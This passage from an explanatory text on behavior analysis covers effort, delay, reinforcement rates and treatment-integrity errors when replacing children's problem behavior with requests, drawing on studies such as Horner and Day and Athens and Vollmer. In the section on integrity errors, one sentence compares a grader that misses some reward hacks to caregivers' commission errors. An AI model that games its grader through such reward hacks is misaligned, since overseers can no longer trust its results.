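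All of these are single-case experiments, which compare the same person's behavior under different conditions and can give convincing evidence about cause. In the picture-exchange study, the researchers used a reversal design, in which they changed the effort of asking and later changed it back. If aggression falls each time asking gets easier and returns each time it gets harder, then growing older, getting used to the therapist and practicing the request are poor explanations, because none of them would reverse each time the effort changed. A group trial that found a small average difference between two sets of children would be weaker evidence about why any one child stopped hitting.

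Such experiments can't show for what proportion of children effort is decisive, or how large its effect typically is, because four people are too few to estimate either. Researchers also probably publish clear cases more readily than muddled ones. More than 200 single-case articles on functional communication training have been published, but few compare an easy request with a hard one. Houck, Dracobly and Baak (2022), in *A Practitioner's Guide for Selecting Functional Communication Responses*, found very little research on how to choose the request, and limited research that followed people for more than 30 days.

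Falcomata and colleagues compared requests that participants could make with little prompting and requests that needed more help. Some participants used both kinds about equally and showed similar levels of problem behavior with each. This goes against a simple effort account but doesn't directly refute it, because needing a prompt is not the same as finding a request strenuous. It does suggest that once a request is easy enough, making it easier still may achieve little.

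Counting responses can also mislead. When Peter's schedule went from FR 3 to FR 1, he could get as much help as before with a third as many signs. If he did, a graph of signs per minute would show a decline in asking. Likewise, a child whose hitting used to work occasionally may hit less when it starts to work every time, because the child needs fewer hits to get the same result. Counting how many breaks or toys each behavior earns avoids the problem.

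### How effort could enter the choice

Psychologists have mostly assumed that effort is unpleasant. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, traces this view to William James in 1890 and adopts a definition of physical effort as the feeling of moving against resistance or of having tired muscles. In his theory, when hard work is repeatedly rewarded, the feeling of effort becomes associated with reward and so becomes less unpleasant. If so, a request that loses to aggression in the first week might compete with it after months of being rewarded, even if it is no easier to make.

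In the generalized matching law, effort can be part of the bias $b$. An analyst can then measure $b$ without any theory of what effort is, but the measurement describes the preference without explaining it.

Another approach treats effort as a price and subtracts it. Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, write the value of putting effort $e$ into a task of difficulty $d$ as

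$$U(e)=r\,\frac{e}{d+e}-c\,e,$$

where $r$ is the reward for success and $c$ is the cost of each unit of effort. The fraction is the chance of success, which rises with effort and falls with difficulty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount of effort:

$$e^*=\sqrt{\frac{d\,r}{c}}-d.$$

With a difficulty of 5, a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 2, the best effort is about 2.1. Halving the reward to 1 reduces it to zero. If the reward stays at 2 and the difficulty increases, the best effort rises to a maximum of 2.5 at a difficulty of 2.5, then falls to zero at a difficulty of 10. The best effort is low for very easy tasks because they need little, and for very hard ones because more effort barely improves the result. For a child whose speech strangers rarely understand, trying harder to speak clearly may help too little to be worth the effort. Giving up on speech is then the sensible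 choice.

Treating effort as a constant bias can lead to different advice than subtracting it from the payoff. Suppose a break is worth 3 units to a child, and the effort of hitting subtracts 1 while the effort of requesting subtracts 2. The net values are 2 and 1, so if choice follows their ratio, the child hits twice as often as asking. If the breaks after both behaviors are lengthened until each is worth 9, the net values become 8 and 7, and the split is nearly even. If effort is a constant bias, lengthening both breaks doesn't change the split. Horner and Day's experiments can't show which model is right, because they varied the terms of the request and not the value of what it earned.

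In one experiment, mice were evidently sensitive to effort, but a large enough difference in reward outweighed it. Alabi, Fortunato and Fuccillo (2019), in *Behavioral Paradigms to Probe Individual Mouse Differences in Value-Based Decision Making*, let mice choose between two levers that gave different amounts of a liquid food. The larger reward was 15 microliters and took 10 or 15 presses, while the smaller one took 2. The extra presses had little influence on choice when the smaller reward was 5 microliters, but a clear influence when it was 10.

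This result also counts against the idea that animals choose whatever gives the most reward per response. At ten presses, the large reward gave 1.5 microliters per press, while the 5-microliter reward gave 2.5, so by that measure the mice should have preferred the smaller one. One reason they didn't may be that every choice, large or small, was followed by five seconds for drinking and a one-second pause, so a mouse that took the small reward spent the same six seconds for a third of the food.

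Behavior analysts call the number of responses per unit of reinforcer the unit price. The term comes from operant demand, which studies how much of something a person will work for as each unit takes more responses. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* reviews 31 experiments from 2017 to 2025, seven of them mainly about reducing challenging behavior. Most of those seven examined how well a treatment lasts when requests are reinforced less often, but Rooker and colleagues treated self-injury that had resisted other treatment and that, like the hand mouthing, needed no social reward. They gave people tasks that kept them responding at a high rate for strong reinforcers, and this disrupted the self-injury. So an alternative behavior can win even when it takes a lot of work, if the reinforcers are strong enough.

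Effort also takes time, which could matter even to a learner that doesn't get tired. That is one reason the idea might apply to language models.

### Is it effort or just delay?

A signed sentence takes longer than a single sign, so Paul waited longer for his break when he had to use the sentence. Peter also waited longer when he had to make three requests instead of one. Mary's experiment showed that delay alone can be enough to make a request fail. Delay could therefore explain all three of Horner and Day's results without any role for effort.

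In the concatenated matching law, the effect of delay depends on the ratio between the two delays, so a few seconds of signing can matter even though they are far fewer than Mary's 20. Getting a break after four seconds instead of one is as big a disadvantage as getting it after 20 instead of five. The skeptic's explanation therefore can't be dismissed on the clinical data from Paul and Peter.

Laboratory studies of effort also confound effort with delay, and the difference in delay can be large. Lopez-Cruz, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Refining the study of decision-making in animals*, timed mice that had to touch a screen repeatedly for a large milkshake reward. Six touches took about 5.5 seconds, 12 took about 12 and 18 took about 19, while the small reward needed a single touch that took a quarter of a second. A mouse that turns down the large reward at 18 touches may therefore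 be avoiding either the effort or the delay.

The researchers dealt with this by adding the same delay after the mouse chose the small reward, and by designing a new task in which both rewards needed only one touch, but the mouse had to rear up on its hind legs to reach the target for the larger one. Untreated mice kept choosing the larger reward fairly consistently even when its target was 6 centimeters up, which isn't surprising because it was eight times the size of the other. After a dose of haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine, they switched toward the low target as the other one was raised. They could still reach the high target when it was the only one available, so the drug had changed their preference rather than their physical ability. In this task, effort affected choice even though there was hardly any difference in waiting time between the two rewards.

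*Concurrent Second-Order Schedules* (Sealey, Sumpter and colleagues, 2005) more directly separates the effect of the number of pecks from the effect of time. Six hens worked on two keys, each requiring a small unit of work, and completed units earned wheat on a variable-interval schedule. In one comparison, both units lasted 8 seconds, but one needed two pecks and the other eight. In others, both needed two pecks, but one lasted 2 seconds and the other 8 or 16. The researchers repeated each comparison with three different divisions of food between the keys, so they could separate bias toward one kind of unit from the effect of the food.

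Both changes produced a bias. When time was equal, the hens completed more of the two-peck units than of the eight-peck ones, though by less than 4 to 1. When the number of pecks was equal, they completed more of the short units than of the long ones, again by less than the difference in duration. Some of the apparent dislike of pecking may be a preference for reaching a visible milestone sooner. In the two-peck unit, the key went dark after the first peck and the hen then only had to wait, and earlier experiments had found that animals prefer a wait whose first part is short.

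Other bird experiments have given mixed results on how much work matters when the delay to food is the same. Sealey and colleagues cite Neuringer (1969), who found only small differences between waiting for food and pecking for it over the same period, and concluded that duration was what mattered. Davison, Alsop and Dennison (1988) found virtually no preference. But Grossbard and Mazur (1986), in *A comparison of delays and ratio requirements in self-control choice*, found that pigeons preferred the option without work when the delays were equal. Pecking takes a pigeon very little effort, which may be why its effect is easy to miss.

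Effort does seem to influence behavior separately from time, though in animals its influence is often weaker. In people, the best evidence probably comes from Zhou's sleeves, which added resistance to a movement but only a little time, and behavior still shifted. Verguts and colleagues argue that an animal should distinguish effort from time because climbing and waiting call for different responses.

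The distinction between effort and delay makes no difference to most treatment decisions, because a short, simple request is both easier and quicker. It matters when the easier response is not the quicker one. For example, a speech device may need only a light touch but take several seconds to start up and talk. The device should help a great deal if effort is the child's main obstacle, but if delay is, the child may do better with a vigorous wave that the teacher notices at once.

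Time spent on a behavior can be a misleading measure of preference when the alternatives differ in effort. Beautrais and Davison raised the number of pecks in each unit of work on one key. Their pigeons completed relatively more units on the easier key but spent relatively more time on the harder one. Judged by time alone, the birds would seem to prefer extra work. But if a unit on one key takes five times as long and a bird completes equal numbers on both, it will spend five-sixths of its working time on the slow key without preferring it. Similarly, a child who spends most of a session struggling with a communication device may not prefer it.

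### Finding out what is easy for whom

The effort a request takes depends on the person making it. Houck and colleagues describe a man who injured himself for attention and spent much of the day with his head down because of a condition affecting his neck. To hand someone a picture, he would first have had to look up to find them. Dracobly and Smith (2012) instead had caregivers give him attention when he raised his head, which would be an odd way for most people to ask for company but was something he already did before injuring himself.

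The Mand Topography Assessment (a "mand" is a request) is a more systematic way of choosing. The therapist tries each candidate request ten times, starting with the least help and adding more until the person manages it, then ranks the requests by how much prompting they needed. The ranking is a reasonable place to start, but it measures how easily a person can produce a request under instruction, which can change. In work by Chambers and Rehfeldt, some participants learned to ask with pictures faster than with signs but preferred signing by the end. Harding and colleagues taught three people several ways of asking, and all three came to prefer speech.

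However easy a request is to make, someone also has to notice it. Houck and colleagues point out that a picture card is quick to teach but easy to overlook in a loud room. A child who has to hold one up several times before anyone responds is working as Peter did when he had to sign three times, whatever schedule the treatment plan specifies. People rarely overlook aggression. Houck and colleagues therefore suggest teaching more than one request from the start, such as a picture card and a device that speaks, and honoring all of them until the person settles on one.

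## How often each behavior pays

Because adults overlook requests more easily than aggression, a child in a busy classroom may get attention after nearly every punch but after only half of the requests, even if the staff mean to honor them all. If the matching law holds outside the laboratory, differences like this should affect how often the child hits and asks.

### Matching with real problem behavior

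In *An application of the matching law to severe problem behavior*, Borrero and Vollmer (2002) observed four people with developmental disabilities in ordinary interactions, recording problem behavior, appropriate behavior and what followed each. They applied the matching equation to these records and found that, for all four people, problem behavior's share of the recorded behavior was close to its share of the reinforcers.

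Observation can't show that the reinforcers caused this division. Suppose a mother responds to half of her son's requests and half of his outbursts. If he makes 30 requests and has 10 outbursts one day, she responds to 15 requests and 5 outbursts. If his numbers are reversed the next day, hers are too. On both days, requests make up the same share of his behavior as of her responses, but only because her responses follow his behavior.

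In *Concurrent Reinforcement Schedules for Problem Behavior and Appropriate Behavior*, Borrero, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by setting the reinforcement rates themselves. They worked with children whose problem behavior and appropriate behavior served the same function, and reinforced both on concurrent variable-interval (VI) schedules, where a child who hits twice as often doesn't get twice as many reinforcers. The children's relative response rates still approximated the relative rates of reinforcement. This is much better evidence that reinforcement controls how the children divided their responses between the two behaviors, and it extends Herrnstein's result from pecking to severe problem behavior.

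Borrero and colleagues also note that such tests are difficult in a clinic, partly because behavior needs time to settle. Herrnstein kept his pigeons on each pair of schedules for at least 16 sessions, but few clinicians would want to reinforce a child's self-injury for that long to get a stable measurement.

Deciding what counts as one reinforced response can also be hard. Suppose a girl hits in ten bursts of five and makes 20 requests, and each burst and each request brings one break. Hitting earns a third of the breaks. If the analyst counts bursts, hitting is also a third of her behavior, which is perfect matching. If the analyst counts every hit, hitting is 71% of her behavior, and she seems to have a strong bias toward it.

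Sy, Borrero and Borrero (2017), in *Characterizing Response-Reinforcer Relations in the Natural Environment*, considered how long reinforcers lasted as well as how often they came. If a tantrum brings ten minutes with a tablet and a request brings one minute, each has earned one reinforcer, but the tantrum has earned ten times as much tablet time.

Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *Matching Law Tutorial for Practitioners*, describe a 1992 experiment by Neef and colleagues in which special education students chose between two stacks of math problems, each on its own VI schedule. When both stacks earned the same kind of reward, the students divided their work about as the matching law predicts. Reed and Martens later made one stack harder, and students showed a substantial bias toward the easier one. Reed and Kaplan conclude that students may prefer easier work even when harder work brings more reinforcement.

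Good matching on interval schedules is rather discouraging for treatment. If requests produce four times as many breaks as hitting does, hitting still makes up 20% of the combined total of requests and hitting under strict matching, and 25% with a sensitivity of 0.8. Borrero and colleagues then used DRA and extinction to reduce the children's problem behavior.

### When every request and every hit works

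In everyday treatment, the request and the problem behavior often both work every time, as Leo's card and his biting did. In *Effects of continuous and intermittent reinforcement for problem behavior*, Worsdell, Iwata and colleagues (2000) taught a request to five people who were aggressive or injured themselves to get something from other people. At first, the researchers reinforced every request and every instance of problem behavior.

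One participant switched to the request on these equal terms. For the other four, the researchers kept reinforcing every request but reinforced problem behavior less and less often, going from every instance to every second, third, fifth and so on. All four shifted toward the request as reinforcement for problem behavior became rarer.

The generalized matching law offers a way to interpret the point at which someone switches. Suppose every request earns a reinforcer, and problem behavior earns one every $n$ times. If the person does both equally often, requests bring $n$ times as many reinforcers. Putting this into the equation gives

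$$1=b\,n^{a},$$

so the request draws level when $n^a$ equals the bias toward problem behavior, $1/b$. At a sensitivity of 0.8, FR 2 for problem behavior is enough to offset a bias of 1.7 to 1. FR 3 offsets 2.4 to 1, and FR 5 offsets 3.6 to 1. On this reading, the participant who switched at FR 1 had no bias toward problem behavior, or a bias toward the request. The exact figures depend on a sensitivity borrowed mostly from animals on interval schedules, but the equation does explain why the same schedule could be enough for one person and not for another.

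Problem behavior also takes more work on a leaner schedule, so Worsdell's results have the same ambiguity as Horner and Day's experiment with Peter. The schedules also became leaner over time, so participants generally had more practice with the request when they reached the leanest ones.

Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002), in *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, raised another objection, that the leanest schedules in Worsdell's study may have amounted to extinction. On a schedule that reinforces every tenth hit, a child who hits four times in a session gets nothing. The therapist would reinforce the tenth hit, but the child can't find that out without hitting more.

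Kelley and colleagues therefore reinforced problem behavior on the same intermittent schedule before and while they taught a request. They worked with three children at school. Roger, 10, hit and shoved people to get things he liked, and his reinforcer in the study was 20 seconds with a dish scrubber. Gary, 9, was aggressive to escape instructions. Jennifer, 10, threw and shoved objects, both to escape instructions and to get attention. Roger made his request by clapping his hands, and the other two made theirs by touching a card.

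The researchers reinforced one in eight aggressive acts on average for Roger and Gary, and one in six disruptive acts for Jennifer. They based these figures on the largest number of problem behaviors they had seen a child perform at school before getting a reinforcer, so they reinforced problem behavior about as rarely as a teacher might realistically manage.

Roger learned to clap, and his aggression fell. Gary had not learned to use the card after 24 sessions, and Jennifer rarely touched it without help during her 27. Gary began to use the card only when aggression no longer got him breaks. His aggression then fell gradually, and the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the comparison at a new school.

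Gary's result suggests that schedules alone may not predict treatment outcomes. Each touch of the card earned eight times as much as an aggressive act, which by the calculation above should have offset a bias of about 5 to 1. His bias may have been even stronger, but it seems more likely that he had too little experience of what the card could do. The matching law concerns reinforcers that a person has collected. If a child never touches the card on his own, he collects nothing for doing so, however generous the schedule is.

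Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that more sessions might have helped, but 24 sessions is already a long time to reinforce aggression while waiting for a child to discover a better option. A therapist would probably want to prompt the request often, make it easier or further reduce the reinforcement for problem behavior.

### Reinforcement by mistake

Extinction alone didn't work for Jennifer. The therapist stopped giving her breaks for disruption, but when she threw her materials out of the therapist's reach, she often got a short break anyway because the materials were gone. Her disruption fell below its original level only when the therapist also blocked her attempts to throw things.

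More often, the accidental reinforcement comes from people. Treatment integrity is how closely caregivers follow a treatment plan, usually measured as the percentage of opportunities on which they respond correctly. In DRA, an adult who fails to reinforce a request makes an omission error, and one who reinforces problem behavior makes a commission error. *Effects of Blended Integrity Failures on Reinforcement-Based Interventions* (Jones, 2021) cites observational research in which errors may have outnumbered correct responses.

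Jones also describes St. Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman's (2010) experiments, the main ones on how much these errors matter. College students clicked on circles on a computer screen to earn points. One kind of click stood in for problem behavior and the other for the alternative response. At first, only the "problem" clicks earned points. The researchers then gave a point for every alternative click and none for problem clicks, and the students largely stopped making problem clicks.

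Next, the researchers introduced errors at random, lowering integrity to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Some students experienced omission errors, some commission errors and some both. The definitions imply the following chances of earning a point for each alternative click and each problem click:

| Integrity | Omission errors only | Commission errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% vs. 0% | 100% vs. 0% | 100% vs. 0% |
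| 80% | 80% vs. 0% | 100% vs. 20% | 80% vs. 20% |
| 60% | 60% vs. 0% | 100% vs. 40% | 60% vs. 40% |
| 40% | 40% vs. 0% | 100% vs. 60% | 40% vs. 60% |
| 20% | 20% vs. 0% | 100% vs. 80% | 20% vs. 80% |

Omission errors alone didn't undermine DRA at any level of integrity. With commission errors, either alone or combined with omission errors, DRA stopped working when integrity fell below 60%. The researchers found the same pattern with two people with disabilities who had problem behavior at school.

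Jones attributes the failure to problem behavior having begun to earn more reinforcement than the alternative. This explanation fits the combined errors well, since the advantage reverses between 60% and 40% integrity. It doesn't fit commission errors alone, because every alternative click still earned a point, while problem clicks earned one at most 80% of the time.

This has a few possible explanations. The students had first earned all their points from problem clicks, so they may have been biased toward them. They may also have found it hard to tell 100% from 60% while clicking quickly. And a treatment can fail without the alternative becoming the worse option. If a child makes twice as many requests as hits, the hitting is still a problem.

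A single integrity figure can mislead because the two kinds of error have different effects. Suppose a child makes 20 requests and hits 20 times in a day, and the staff respond correctly on 32 of the 40 occasions, for 80% integrity. If all eight mistakes are missed requests, asking works 60% of the time and hitting never works. If all eight are breaks given after hitting, asking always works, but hitting works 40% of the time, more often than on the FR 3 schedule that Worsdell used. A grader that catches only some reward hacks also makes commission errors, because it rewards the hacks it misses.

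Failing to reinforce some requests is harmless only if problem behavior earns nothing. In *A Translational Model of Treatment Integrity Failures During Differential Reinforcement Without Extinction*, Glover (2021) adapted the clicking task to deliberately reinforce both responses, with more favorable reinforcement for the appropriate one. She then omitted some of the reinforcers for the appropriate response, the problem response or both. Early results suggested that omissions for the appropriate response did the most harm.

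This is expected from the ratio of reinforcers for requests to reinforcers for problem behavior. Skipping half of the reinforcers for requests halves that ratio, while skipping half for both behaviors leaves it unchanged. A family that can't use extinction therefore has more reason to worry about unanswered requests than a family that can.

### Why 80% isn't always good enough

Researchers and staff trainers have often treated 80% integrity as adequate. Jones tested this standard with college students on a similar clicking task, using both kinds of error. At 80%, DRA worked consistently when the alternative behavior was reinforced on a ratio schedule, but not when it was reinforced on an interval schedule. In *Nominally Acceptable Integrity Failures Negatively Affect Interventions Involving Intermittent Reinforcement*, Jones and St. Peter (2022) suggest that 80% may have seemed safe in general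 because DRA succeeded at that level with continuous reinforcement.

The difference could matter a lot in classrooms, where teachers can't respond to every raised hand. Suppose a teacher gives a student attention for the first raised hand after each five-minute interval, but also responds by mistake to one in five interruptions. Raising a hand can get the student attention at most 12 times an hour. Interrupting once a minute also gets attention 12 times an hour, and interrupting twice a minute gets it 24 times. Although the teacher ignores 80% of the interruptions, the student can still get more attention by interrupting more often, but not by raising a hand more often.

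Jones describes a 1981 experiment in which Rider gave five rats a choice between two levers, one on a fixed-interval schedule and the other on a variable-ratio schedule. The rats consistently pressed the ratio lever more, even when Rider programmed a higher rate of reinforcement on the interval lever.

The number of responses isn't a perfect measure of preference here, because ratio schedules also make responding faster, as Herrnstein's pigeons showed. But that number is what matters for treatment, because an interruption disturbs the class whether the student prefers interrupting or just does it quickly.

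### When fewer responses earn just as much

Problem behavior, like Peter's signs, can decline simply because less of it is needed to earn each reinforcer. In *A Method for Analyzing Changes in Response Efficiency*, Van Camp, Lerman and Kelley (2001) describe Tacita, a 21-year-old woman with a severe intellectual disability whose teachers wanted help with her screaming. During a functional analysis, any scream lasting at least one second earned her 20 seconds with a toy in one condition and 20 seconds away from tasks in another.

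The percentage of time she spent screaming fell in both conditions. A therapist who looked only at that percentage might have concluded that neither toys nor escape reinforced her screaming, or that she was getting better without treatment.

Van Camp and colleagues also measured how long her screams lasted and how many reinforcers she earned. Her screams got shorter in both conditions, toward the one second needed. But she kept earning about as many reinforcers per session in the toy condition, while she earned fewer and fewer in the escape condition. She was still screaming to get toys, though she screamed less for each one, but escape wasn't maintaining her screaming.

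The effect can be large. If someone earns 20 toys in a ten-minute session by screaming for three seconds each time, screaming takes up 10% of the session. If each scream lasts only one second, screaming takes up 3.3%, a drop of two-thirds, and the person still earns all 20 toys.

Van Camp and colleagues suggest that screaming had probably worked only some of the time in Tacita's daily life, and that she gradually adjusted when it started to work every time. This explanation is plausible, but they caution that their data are correlational because they didn't vary the schedule to test it.

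The same adjustment could have occurred in the first stage of Worsdell's experiment, so a fall in hitting at that stage could partly reflect fewer hits per reinforcer. But the participant who switched under equal terms also made more requests, and more efficient hitting wouldn't explain that by itself.

The counting problem reverses when hitting is reinforced less often. To get the same number of reinforcers from hitting, a person would have to hit twice as often on FR 2 as on FR 1, and five times as often on FR 5. Worsdell's four remaining participants moved toward requests instead, so the shift is hard to dismiss as an artifact of counting.

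### Equal rates and the established behavior

When a request and a problem behavior each produce a reinforcer every time, a person has no reason to switch based on frequency alone. The choice then depends on other factors, such as effort, habit, and the delay and quality of the reinforcer. That is probably why only one of Worsdell's five participants switched to the request under these conditions. Like Hagopian's hospital patients, the participants had a history of getting what they wanted through problem behavior, and the request was new.

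If this is right, equal rates of reinforcement should be better at maintaining a request than at establishing it. Roger's case supports this. After he had learned to clap for the dish scrubber, the researchers gradually reduced reinforcement until clapping was reinforced one time in eight, the same as aggression. He kept clapping, and his aggression stayed low. But he was the only child in the study to switch without extinction, so he may have been more willing to clap than the others were to use a card.

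In *Evaluating Treatment Challenges with Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, Vollmer, Roane and colleagues (1999) first gave three participants DRA without errors, reinforcing every alternative response and no problem behavior, and then carried it out imperfectly. The participants showed a bias toward appropriate behavior, doing more of it than the relative rates of reinforcement would predict. A period of accurate treatment may therefore protect appropriate behavior against some later mistakes, though Glover cites the same study as a warning about schedules that favor problem behavior.

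The evidence on whether the order of conditions matters is mixed. Leon and colleagues (2014) found that the effect of failing to reinforce compliance could depend on how consistently adults had reinforced it in the preceding condition. But one participant complied little at 50% integrity regardless of the preceding condition, and St. Peter Pipkin and colleagues did not find a general effect of order. *Examining Effects of Fidelity Error Sequence during Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, a more recent study, notes that few researchers have tested the question directly.

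If a family can't withhold reinforcement for hitting, it makes sense to give the request a clear advantage at the start, when the child has the least experience with it. Answering every request is part of that, but if every hit is also reinforced, the advantage has to come from something other than the rate of reinforcement.

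## How soon, how much and how good the payoff is

When a child's hitting has to keep being reinforced, a therapist can make its reinforcer arrive later, last less time, or be something the child likes less than the reinforcer for a request. The concatenated matching law doesn't work for a reinforcer that arrives immediately. Research on delay discounting, the drop in a reward's value as its delay grows, provides an equation that does.

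### What waiting costs

The most widely used version came out of James Mazur's experiments with pigeons in the 1980s:

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Here $V$ is the present value of a reward of size $A$ that will arrive after a delay $D$, and $k$ measures how steeply the individual discounts. If $k$ is 0.2 per second, a 20-second delay makes the denominator 5, so the reward keeps one fifth of its value. The value falls fastest in the first few seconds. It drops by half in the first five, but only from a fifth to a ninth between 20 seconds and 40. If anything like this holds for a child, an adult who takes five seconds to notice a picture card halves the value of the reward for using it.

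A curve of this shape, which psychologists call hyperbolic, also predicts that preferences will flip as a reward gets close. If hitting brings a 10-second break at once and asking brings a 30-second break after 20 seconds, then with the same $k$ the two breaks are worth 10 and 6, so the child hits. If both breaks are another 20 seconds away, they are worth 2 and 3.3, so the child prefers the longer one. A child could therefore sincerely agree in the morning to ask for breaks and still hit when the worksheet comes out.

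In 1999, Vollmer, Borrero and colleagues gave two children a choice that Brown (2019) describes in *Development of a Reinforcer Dimension Sensitivity Assessment*. Destructive behavior brought a small reward immediately, while a request brought a better one after a delay. The children stayed with the destructive behavior, but Athens and Vollmer add that the participants waited for the better reward when therapists signaled the delay. The equation doesn't account for signals. Perhaps a child who sees nothing happen for 20 seconds can't tell whether the reward is delayed or isn't coming.

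### Nickels against tokens

In Neef and colleagues' 1992 experiment, students chose between two stacks of math problems, one rewarded every 30 seconds on average and the other every two minutes. Their choices followed the matching law only when both stacks earned the same kind of reward. When the researchers gave tokens from the school's reward program for the first stack and nickels for the second, the students shifted toward the second, although its rewards came about a quarter as often. At a sensitivity of 0.8, a difference in quality has to create a bias of $4^{0.8}$, or about 3 to 1, to cancel a fourfold difference in rate.

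The students had also begun responding to the schedules only after the researchers put countdown timers in front of them, which again suggests that a difference in payoff has little effect until people can see it.

Neef, Mace and Shade added delay to the comparison in 1993. Brown reports that one student's choices followed how soon the reward came and another's followed how good it was, and also cites a 1994 study by Neef, Shade and Miller as evidence that people differ in this way. So quality and delay can each override the rate of reward, but a therapist can't assume that the same one will do so for the next child. Math problems are also an easy test, because neither stack of problems had been rewarded for years, as hitting often has.

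### Seven children whose problem behavior kept paying

Athens and Vollmer ran the fullest test with real problem behavior. Five of the seven children, including Henry, attended an outpatient clinic, and the other two took part at their elementary schools. At first, problem behavior and an appropriate behavior each earned 30 seconds of the same reinforcer, on separate VI 20 s schedules. The appropriate behavior was something the child could already do but rarely did. For Justin it was following instructions, and for the others it was making a request.

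On these equal terms, all seven children used the problem behavior more than the alternative. When both behaviors are reinforced on interval schedules, using both brings more reinforcement than using only one, so a lopsided split suggests a bias that the schedules didn't create.

The researchers then changed how long the reinforcer lasted, how good it was or how soon it came, always in favor of the appropriate behavior. For George and Clark, the two children at school, they changed all three together.

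| Child and usual reward | Problem behavior earned | Appropriate behavior earned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin, breaks | 10-second break | 30-second break | Problem behavior fell slightly but stayed ahead |
| Justin | 5-second break | 45-second break | Compliance took over |
| Lana, toys | 10 seconds with a toy | 30 seconds with the same toy | Aggression fell to zero |
| Justin, breaks | Break with a less-liked toy | Break with a favorite toy | Compliance rose, then slipped back |
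| Justin | Break with a less-liked toy | Break with three favorite toys | Compliance took over |
| Kenneth, attention and breaks | Reprimand | Praise | He switched back and forth |
| Kenneth | Reprimand | Praise, hugs and tickles | Requests took over |
| Corey, toys | Toy after 30 seconds | Toy at once | Problem behavior stayed ahead |
| Corey | Toy after 60 seconds | Toy at once | Requests gradually took over |
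| Henry, breaks | Break after 30 seconds | Break at once | Problem behavior stayed ahead |
| Henry | Break after 60 seconds | Break at once | Problem behavior fell to zero |
| George, attention | 5 seconds of disapproval after 10 seconds | 30 seconds of praise and high fives at once | Requests took over quickly |
| Clark, toys | 5 seconds with a less-liked toy after 10 seconds | 30 seconds with a favorite toy at once | Requests took over quickly |

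Lana was the only one of the first five who switched for good on the first terms the researchers tried. MacNaul and colleagues list her among the children for whom changing one thing failed, but in the original study her aggression gave way both times the researchers shortened its payoff. Each of the other four switched when the researchers widened the gap on the same dimension, although Justin's three toys arguably changed the amount as well as the quality. So most of the failures seem to have happened because the gap was too small. Henry, for example, didn't switch with a thirty-second delay, but he did with a longer one.

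### Why a single change could fall short

Some of the reasons were particular to the child. As sessions went on, Justin stopped playing with his favorite toy and complied less, apparently because he had tired of the toy (satiation). He had asked for things like video games, but the clinic didn't have them, so the researchers gave him more toys instead.

Before Kenneth's treatment, the researchers checked that he preferred praise to reprimands by letting him play with blocks of two colors, one of which brought praise and the other reprimands. He chose the praised color 98% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the colors, he switched to the one that now brought praise. Yet this preference did not reliably carry over when one of the options was aggression. When handing over a card brought the same praise and aggression brought the same reprimands, he went back and forth between the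 two.

Corey's delays were shorter in practice than scheduled. Further hits during a delay did not restart the clock, because the researchers wanted to avoid anything resembling extinction. If a boy hits again 25 seconds into a 30-second delay, the toy arrives five seconds after the second hit. Corey often hit in bursts, so much of his problem behavior may have been rewarded quickly. The study also had no changeover delay, so an immediate reward for asking during the wait could have strengthened the whole sequence of hitting and then asking, though the researchers saw little sign of this.

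Duration has a weakness that the discounting equation helps to explain, because the later part of a long break is itself delayed. If each second of a break has the same value apart from how far off it is, a break that starts after a delay $D$ and lasts for a time $T$ is worth

$$V=\int_{D}^{D+T}\frac{dt}{1+kt}=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1+k(D+T)}{1+kD}.$$

At $k=0.2$, an immediate 30-second break lasts three times as long as a 10-second one but is worth only 1.8 times as much. A 45-second break lasts nine times as long as a 5-second one but is worth only 3.3 times as much.

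The same formula puts delays and durations on a common scale. An immediate 30-second break is worth 3.1 times as much as the same break after 30 seconds, and 5.1 times as much as one after 60 seconds. When treatment failed, the alternative's advantage over problem behavior was 1.8 to 1 for Justin and 3.1 to 1 for Corey and Henry. When it worked, the advantage was 3.3 to 1 for Justin and 5.1 to 1 for Corey and Henry. For Lana, 1.8 to 1 was enough. George and Clark had an advantage of 6.8 to 1 before counting the difference in quality. Nobody measured $k$ for these children, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest a simple reading of the results, in which each child had a bias toward problem behavior and treatment worked once the alternative's total advantage exceeded that bias.

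### Was it the combination or the size?

George and Clark had the quickest and most consistent results. Their behavior changed promptly each time the researchers changed the terms, and neither showed any problem behavior at follow-up, which was after one month for George and two for Clark. Their teachers ran some of the sessions. Clark's aggression had been so severe that the school had put him in a classroom by himself. After the study, he returned to a class with four other children.

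These results don't show that combining dimensions is better than changing one, because the researchers never compared the two in the same child. George and Clark may have been easier to treat than Corey or Kenneth. They also got a larger total advantage, at least on the rough scale above. The combination could have worked because the total advantage was large, in which case one very large difference in a single dimension would have done as well.

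Even if that is right, combining differences is practical because each one can stay small. A teacher can hold off for 10 seconds after a child hits, but waiting a minute is hard in a room with other children. For severe self-injury, where any delay may be too dangerous, the adult can respond at once and still make the response brief and dull. Athens and Vollmer told both teachers to step in immediately if a child attacked classmates or was likely to cause serious harm.

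George's improvement more likely came from the change in what he got for hitting and for requesting than from therapists blocking his blows. They blocked him briefly because he aimed at people's heads, and blocking can itself act as extinction or punishment. But they had blocked him the same way during his functional analysis, and he had kept hitting.

Some of Justin's results are weaker evidence than they look in the table. When the researchers returned to equal breaks at the end of the duration experiment, he didn't go back to his old behavior. That was good for him, but it means something other than the current terms was also affecting his behavior. Corey came down with strep throat during his last phase, and his problem behavior stopped only after the illness, though he had already shifted toward requests in the earlier 60-second phase.

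### Paying for work with food

Hitting is especially hard to replace with compliance when a child hits to escape work. If the therapist rewards compliance with a break, the child must work first to get it, while hitting brings a break immediately. Compliance therefore takes more effort and brings the break later, even when the breaks are identical.

MacNaul's (2020) dissertation describes a study by Lalli and colleagues (1999) in which five people with developmental disabilities earned either a break from work or food for complying. Problem behavior was lowest and compliance highest when compliance earned food, even when problem behavior still earned a break.

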